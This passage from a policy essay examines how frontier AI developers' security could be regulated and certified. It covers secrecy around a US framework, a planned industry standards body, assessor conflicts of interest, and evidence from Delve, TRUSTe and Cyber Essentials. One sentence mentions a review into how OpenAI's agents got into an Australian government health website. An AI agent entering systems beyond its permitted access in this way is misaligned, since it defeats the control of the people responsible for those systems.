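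The critics reply that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would classify models as risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They suggested that it answer publicly, with a classified annex. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework.

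Secrecy has also been uneven. According to reports that Campus Technology cites, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and submitted joint comments, and the White House accepted one of their requests. Smaller developers and customers had no comparable chance to comment, so they know less than the largest companies about rules that apply to those companies and their competitors.

The senators' division into a public part and a classified annex seems right. A government could publish what developers have to achieve, who decides and how to appeal, while keeping its test problems classified, just as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. Security requirements need even less secrecy, because a thief learns almost nothing from a public rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights.

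### Regulators that judge case by case

A regulator can ask each developer for an assurance case and then accept or reject it. This lets the regulator start before the standards bodies finish a complete list of controls.

Operators of nuclear sites in Britain write their own security plans, and the nuclear regulator judges each plan separately. But it publishes the principles that its inspectors use, so operators know what a good plan has to show. A regulator can therefore judge cases individually and still publish its criteria in advance.

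Case-by-case judgement depends heavily on who is judging. Noticing that a 300-page security argument omits an attack route is harder than checking for a lock on a list. In June, Ball wrote that he knew of nobody in the administration with experience in frontier AI. He added that the administration had dismissed a newly hired director of CAISI, NIST's AI centre, within days, and that much of the centre's staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. Ball isn't a neutral witness, because his employer is subject to the government's decisions, and his description is half a year old. But if he was even partly right, case-by-case judgement would have been a poor choice for that administration at that time.

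Developers also need protection against inconsistent decisions. A regulator could accept a traffic limit of one megabyte per second at one company and reject it at another for no good reason. To prevent this, the regulator should give written reasons for each decision, publish them without sensitive details, and allow an appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Over several years, those reasons could become common requirements, which nobody is able to write yet.

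### The accord and the planned industry body

Companies can also exercise some of the four powers over themselves. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, with regulation possible later. Because the accord is voluntary, the government cannot demand evidence under it or penalize a company that breaks its promise. An auditor appointed under the accord could examine the security of a training cluster only if the company included the cluster in the audit.

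Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning something more ambitious, an AI standards body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) also described it as a plan, and by early December there appeared to be no public sign that it had started work.

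SAFA would exercise two of the four powers. The fullest account of its intended tasks is 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would set common standards for safety and security, specify how developers should report incidents and carry out their earlier promises, and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor. The companies had not settled whether it would also test models, or how its work would fit with CAISI's. The planned tasks are close to what a certification scheme needs, since an assessor would finally have one list of requirements that several developers had accepted.

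SAFA, as reported, would lack the federal legal authority of FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers to which supporters compare it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, a government commission oversees its rules, and a broker it expels can lose its business. A developer could leave SAFA if it disliked the findings, and SAFA could not require evidence from a company that never joined.

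Meta seems unlikely to join. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards because Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. According to 李, an earlier White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

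Competitors have other reasons for suspicion. The companies that write the standard could require only what they already do, and could choose requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. But they know more about training clusters than any agency does, and they could probably agree on requirements faster than a legislature. A government could use that knowledge by adopting the industry's list after its own review, adding what the companies left out, and keeping the authority to demand evidence and impose penalties.

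### Authority over developers abroad

Most countries that use frontier models have no frontier developer of their own, so their regulators would have to check clusters in other countries. Australia intends to try this. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, describes the government's plan of 10 November. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", and a new regulator would enforce this with significant penalties. On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website.

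The phrase covers the whole environment, including training, which few other laws do so plainly. But the announced duty to allow independent evaluation applies to the companies' models, not their security controls. If the law keeps that wording, Australia could require good security at a cluster in Texas without having anyone check that it is in place. The government has not yet published a draft law, so it can still extend the evaluation to the security controls.

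Britain has experts at AISI but little authority over developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop dangerous activity.

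BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to permit some independent testing. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed.

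A country that can't inspect a foreign cluster could accept a certificate from an assessor approved by the host country. Governments already do this for many products, under agreements to recognise each other's assessments. For a similar agreement on AI, both governments would have to accept the same requirements and trust each other's process for approving assessors. The host country would also have to let the assessor report serious failures abroad, even when the developer is one of its most important companies.

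## Whether assessors can be trusted: the record of other schemes

A government that accepts a foreign certificate relies on an assessor it did not choose and cannot observe. Insurers and customers are often in the same position with domestic certificates. All three rely on the fifth premise, that the assessor is competent and independent, and on an assumption behind all five premises, that certified organisations are safer than others. Nobody has certified enough AI environments to test either idea, but other schemes have long records, and researchers have examined a few of them closely.

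### Competence, independence and impartiality

An assessor is competent if she has the knowledge and skill to find the faults that matter. She is independent if she has no tie to the company, such as shares, a consulting contract or the hope of a job, that gives her a stake in the result. She is impartial if she judges on the evidence alone. An engineer whom a developer dismissed last year may be competent and financially independent of it but not impartial. A retired judge could be independent and impartial but know too little about server hardware, such as baseboard management controllers, to be competent.

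Outsiders can't observe an assessor's impartiality directly, but they can check its independence fairly easily because contracts and shareholdings leave records. Most schemes therefore regulate independence as a proxy for impartiality.

In AI security, competence and independence conflict because many of the people who understand training clusters work for developers, used to work for them or would like to. A ban on all past ties would leave a scheme with assessors who had never seen a large cluster. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise. FedRAMP, for example, bars a firm for two years from assessing a service it has advised on.

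### Who chooses and pays

In most schemes, the company under assessment chooses the assessor and pays the fee. An assessor who fails a client may therefore lose it. Let V be the income the assessor expects from a client in future, p the chance that the client leaves after failing, q the chance that somebody discovers an undeserved pass, and L what the discovery would cost the assessor. An assessor who cared only about money would pass an undeserving client whenever

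p × V > q × L

Suppose a client pays an assessor $400,000 a year and would stay for five years, so V, the value of keeping the client, is $2 million. If half of all failed clients leave, failing this one costs the assessor $1 million on average. If outsiders discover only one undeserved pass in fifty, L, the assessor's loss when one is discovered, would have to exceed $50 million before failing the client became more profitable than passing it.

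Most assessors also care about their reputation and about doing the job properly, so the formula exaggerates the temptation. But standards can fall even if no assessor lies. A company can ask several firms how long an assessment will take and how many questions they will ask, then hire the least demanding, so the strict firms lose business.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes this pressure in the testing of security products. The Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US defence department, recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a computer system should inspect it. Under the scheme that followed, the NSA evaluated products itself. Two later schemes, FIPS 140 for cryptographic equipment and the Common Criteria for many kinds of product, gave the testing to commercial laboratories that the manufacturer chooses and pays. A government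 body still grants the certificate and can withdraw a laboratory's licence. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which a government body had withdrawn one, and they report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

One of their examples is the Ingenico i3300, a shop terminal on which customers type their card's PIN. The specification required such terminals to resist or detect devices that record PINs. An attacker could cut a small hole in this one, hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs, and fit the recording device in a compartment in the back. The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal or get its report. It later emerged that a licensed laboratory had done the work but that no government certification body had taken part. The British banking association behind the arrangement called such terminals "evaluated"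 rather than "certified", but some manufacturers ignored the difference in their advertising. Because the laboratory's name was secret, q was close to zero.

The other main example is the IBM 4758, a device banks used to guard cryptographic keys. Its hardware and core software had earned the highest FIPS 140 level, but the evaluation did not include the banking software that ran on it. In 2001, a researcher found a flaw in that software that let an attacker extract the keys after about two days of computing. The assessor did sound work, but the scope of the assessment was too narrow.

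Murdoch and colleagues chose both products because their security had failed. The cases show how certification can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether uncertified products were any better.

Removing the outside assessor does not solve the problem. A company that assesses itself has even more to lose by reporting a failure than a hired assessor does, because it can lose the contract. Before the US defence department created CMMC, its contractors had to meet the requirements of SP 800-171 but mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently implementing the required controls, which is good evidence that self-assessment was unreliable. The finding doesn't show that outside assessors would have made the contractors more secure, and the suspension of CMMC's second phase has delayed the chance to find out.

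### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its customers alleged that Delve generated reports that already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, and that audit firms then signed them without independent checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies this.

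The main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of documents, many of them drafts. The writer counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports had the same tests and results. Each stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, in a sentence with the same word missing. Every report also stated that there had been no significant changes among key staff and that no customer had left.

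Separate audits of 259 companies would be very unlikely to produce these results. If each company had a 90% chance of having no significant staff change during its audit period, and the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, it would be only 7%. The text was almost certainly copied, but that alone doesn't prove that auditors signed it without checking. They could have tested the controls later and corrected the drafts. deepdelver reports comparing some final versions with their drafts and finding that only the signature differed.

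Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports. According to Delve, it gives the auditors a draft and access to the evidence, and they then test the controls. Delve adds that standard sets of controls naturally lead to similar reports. That explains why two reports might list the same controls, but not why they would have identical results.

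Chief executive Kaushik conceded more in a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said it was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting automation that interacted with audit work, and offering free repeat audits to all active customers. He also described the leak as a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences, and accused the writer of fabricating claims and choosing screenshots selectively. But his statement that the attacker took the company's own audit spreadsheet suggests that the spreadsheet is genuine. The free audits suggest that Delve expected customers to doubt the first ones, though they are not an admission of fraud.

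Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary written while the dispute was still developing, says such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

Even if every audit was honest, the arrangement weakened independence. Delve's customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from its network, but the writer claims that more than 99% of them used one of two firms over six months. An audit firm that gets hundreds of clients through one company could lose all of them by being strict with a few, so V in the formula is the income from the whole group. The price is another warning sign. The writer says that Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits.

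The case doesn't show whether Delve's customers suffered more break-ins than other companies. If they did, it may be because companies that want a quick, cheap report already had poor security, or because Delve's process improved their security less than a proper audit would have.

A customer who read only one of these reports would probably have noticed nothing odd, because the pattern is visible only across many reports. Almost nobody can compare that many, because SOC 2 reports are usually confidential. A professional body that collected every report could have run the writer's text search in an afternoon.

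### Certified websites that were less trustworthy

Better statistics on certification exist for websites. In the 2000s, many sites displayed seals to assure visitors that their personal data would be safe. The best-known seal came from the company TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular ones. It judged whether sites were trustworthy using data from the firm SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's programs signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed software from the sites to check it for spyware.

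| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

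He uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so seeing the seal should have slightly lowered a well-informed visitor's trust in a site.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A dishonest site gains more from looking honest, so it has a stronger reason to apply, and a lenient certifier lets it in. He found that TRUSTe relied largely on what sites said about themselves. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years and, by its own account, none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

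TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. One of the four sites Edelman singled out had never held a seal and was on the public list by mistake. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly, whereas TRUSTe would "err on the side" of trusting companies. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that most users would side with SiteAdvisor if the two disagreed.

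Both sides could be right about what TRUSTe did. Suppose 8% of applicants were untrustworthy before they applied, and the required changes reduced this to 5.4%. Certification would then have improved these sites, although they were still worse on average than sites that never applied. Edelman's comparison can't rule this out, because it doesn't show what the certified sites were like beforehand. Weak requirements also explain part of the result. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or large amounts of email, so a competent and honest assessor could have certified a site responsible for both.

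The BBBOnLine seal looks better in the table, and Edelman attributes this to its more detailed checks, but the evidence is thin. If its members had been no better than other sites, there would still have been about a 7% chance that three or fewer of the 287 failed. Edelman writes that the result holds for more complex sites, but his table's figure for those sites is negative and not statistically significant.

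BBBOnLine, like TRUSTe, charged the sites it certified, so payment by the applicant doesn't always lead to lenient checks. But its fate fits the theory in another way, as it had issued only 631 certificates, while TRUSTe had well over a thousand members. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications and closed the programme to new applicants before Edelman published.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

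The evidence for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is more favourable. At the basic level, an organisation answers questions about the scheme's five technical controls and a certifier reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's machines. The British government promotes the scheme by saying that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

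This kind of comparison can confuse the effect of certification with differences between the firms that apply and those that don't, since many applicants probably took security seriously already. Suppose careful firms have a 1% yearly chance of making a claim and careless firms 5%, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, the yearly claim rates would be 1.4% for certified firms and 3.8% for the others. Certified firms would make 63% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. Selection would have to be much stronger to produce a 92% gap by itself, so the controls probably help, but the figure doesn't show by how much. Insurance policies also differ in what they cover, which affects how often firms claim.

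Researchers at Lancaster University avoided the problem of selection by testing the controls directly, on networks modelled on those of small firms. The controls stopped or weakened nearly all of a sample of attacks that use widely available tools to exploit known flaws. This is good evidence that the controls work against such attacks when they are set up properly. It doesn't show how many certified firms have set them up properly, and spies who want model weights wouldn't limit themselves to widely available tools.

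An insurer needs only a correlation, so it can use the 92% even if selection explains most of it. But if a government makes certification compulsory, careless firms will need the certificate too, and it will no longer distinguish them from careful ones. The only benefit left will be any improvement certification makes to firms' security.

### Why AI developers will not supply such numbers

Edelman could compare half a million websites, but a scheme for frontier AI developers might have only twenty companies. Suppose ten are certified and each has a 10% chance of a breach each year, while the other ten each have a 20% chance. Half the risk would be an excellent result, but in an average year only one certified developer and two uncertified ones would suffer a breach.

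Chance alone could easily produce that difference. If all twenty developers had the same 15% risk, the uncertified group would still have a 37% chance of having more breaches. Chance could also hide a real difference. If the risk were 10% for certified developers and 20% for uncertified ones, there would be a 16% chance each year that the certified group had more breaches and a 21% chance of a tie. A study would need about 200 developer-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. With ten developers in each group, that would take twenty years, during which the attackers, the hardware and the requirements would all change.

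More years of data would not correct for breaches that nobody notices. Good security includes good detection, so certified developers may notice a larger share of their breaches. If certified developers have breaches at a rate of 10% a year and notice 80% of them, while other developers have breaches at a rate of 20% and notice 40%, both groups would report breaches at a rate of 8% a year, and anyone who counted only reported breaches would wrongly conclude that certification was useless.

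A scheme can measure how well its assessors find faults more easily than it can measure its effect on breaches, because one cluster contains many possible faults. With the developer's agreement, someone could plant 20 harmless faults, such as an unlisted dummy checkpoint or a raised traffic limit, and count how many the assessor finds. An assessor who found 12 would have an estimated detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. That interval is wide, but the test would still reveal an assessor who checks almost nothing.

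A scheme could also send two teams to examine the same cluster separately. If one finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since a fault that one team misses is often hard for the other to find too. Both methods test the fifth premise within months, though neither shows that fewer thefts follow.

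### Changing the assessor's incentives

Each of the usual remedies changes one term in the formula. Accreditation is meant to raise q, the chance that somebody discovers an undeserved pass. It works only if the accreditor examines actual assessments and is willing to punish bad assessors. Murdoch and colleagues' account of licensed laboratories suggests that accreditors are often unwilling to punish. An accreditor may hesitate to remove one of very few qualified firms, and it may depend on the fees of the firms it accredits. To check actual assessments, it could repeat a random sample of them and publish how often the results differ.

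Assigning the assessor reduces p, because the client can't then leave a strict one. Pooled fees support this by having every developer pay into a common fund, from which the scheme's operator, whether a government department or the planned industry body, pays assessors a fixed amount whatever they find. The proposed AAL-3 already includes payment by someone other than the developer.

The best evidence for changing how assessors are chosen, paid and checked comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with the state's regulator at 473 factories. For about half of them, picked at random, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to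 report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Random assignment rules out selection as the explanation, so this is evidence that the changes worked. But the experiment made several changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Repeating a judgement about the security of a training cluster would also be much harder than repeating a smoke measurement.

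Assigning assessors to developers has drawbacks in AI security. If a developer gets a new assessor every year, five firms will know its weaknesses after five years, and each is a target for spies. Rotating assessors every three years would be a sensible compromise. An official list may also include firms that know little about accelerators, so developers should be able to object to an assignment for stated reasons, but not to pick a replacement. Public bodies can also be slow. Murdoch and colleagues accept that moving from a single government evaluator to competing laboratories had good economic reasons, but question whether manufacturers should choose the laboratory when other people have to rely on the result.

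Liability raises L. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests that certifiers should be liable for negligence. This would make careless work expensive, but an assessor with $10 million in assets and insurance can't pay the $50 million needed in the earlier example. Victims also have to learn of the theft before they can sue. High liability might drive small specialist firms out of the market and lead the remaining firms to fill their reports with disclaimers. Liability would probably work best with compulsory insurance, since insurers would then have a reason to examine how assessors work.

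Edelman's more modest proposal is for regulators to publish complaints about certified organisations, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. For AI, the publisher would have to delay releasing details of any unfixed flaw, but it could publish the number of complaints and what the certifier did about them. This costs little and makes it harder for a certifier to ignore complaints.

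### What internal auditors can add

Companies can also check themselves with internal auditors, who are employees or contractors. They examine how the company manages its risks, report to the board, and are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. An internal auditor's job is to find out whether the traffic limit works, whereas a security manager has a reason to tell the board that it does.

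*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three ways to staff an internal audit team. Using employees exposes fewer secrets to outsiders, but employees may be less independent than an outside firm. In a mixed arrangement, an internal head of audit could keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company while outside specialists examine the rest. The paper classes the protection of model weights as a "system-level" audit, for which many ordinary IT and security auditing skills are useful. This seems right for access lists and logs, but perhaps optimistic for accelerator firmware.

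Internal auditors can't satisfy the fifth premise, because the developer employs or hires them and its board can replace them. But they can make an outside assessment much better, since they can repeat tests between visits and know where engineers take shortcuts. The outside assessor can recheck a sample of their work. For example, if the internal team checked 200 releases of weights and got 20 of them wrong, an assessor who rechecked 20 of the 200 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one error.

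The internal audit team's independence depends largely on who can dismiss its head. The board should make that decision, and the outside assessor should be able to speak to the head of audit without managers present. If a developer has no internal auditors, or its security chief runs them, the assessor has much less to rely on.

### Britain's plan for AI auditors

Britain is trying to improve assessors before it certifies more AI systems. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market but found the quality of their services unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Besides a quality mark for auditors' methods, the government considered accrediting assurance firms or certifying individual professionals.

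The government chose to start with individual professionals rather than firms. The firms offer such different services that general requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and there were few standards on which to base accreditation. The government also thought the market too immature to benefit fully from either accreditation or the quality mark. Even for individuals, it warned that immediately creating a regulated industry body and a professional standard might be premature, so it planned to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, and to develop a professional certificate or register from those.

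ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes its head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, welcoming the attention to independence, competence and ethics. She pointed out that assessors can already use ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, although people disagree about whether it is enough for AI.

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced the launch of the planned consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a framework of skills, and map the information that assessors need from clients. AI auditing is likely to be the first field with a professional certificate. The announcement reports no finished work, and if the consortium keeps to its schedule, the first year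 will end around June 2027.

Starting with individual auditors makes sense as a way to improve competence. Research for the roadmap found that assurance firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because relevant courses are expensive and few have practical use. But the plan does little about firms' dependence on fees from the developers they audit. If an auditor's employer depends on one large developer, she faces the same pressure to pass that developer however well qualified she is. A voluntary code carries no penalty for giving in to that pressure. A register could help if she could lose her licence for signing an undeserved pass, since she would then have a personal reason to resist her employer.

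The proposed profession also covers more than assessing an AI environment requires. According to the research, AI auditors must be able to evaluate the effects of AI on society as well as technical compliance. Someone could earn a certificate for that and know very little about management networks. The UK Cyber Security Council already sets professional standards for different cyber security specialisms. Adding a specialism in AI environments would probably produce suitable assessors sooner, because people who can already audit a data centre have less to learn.
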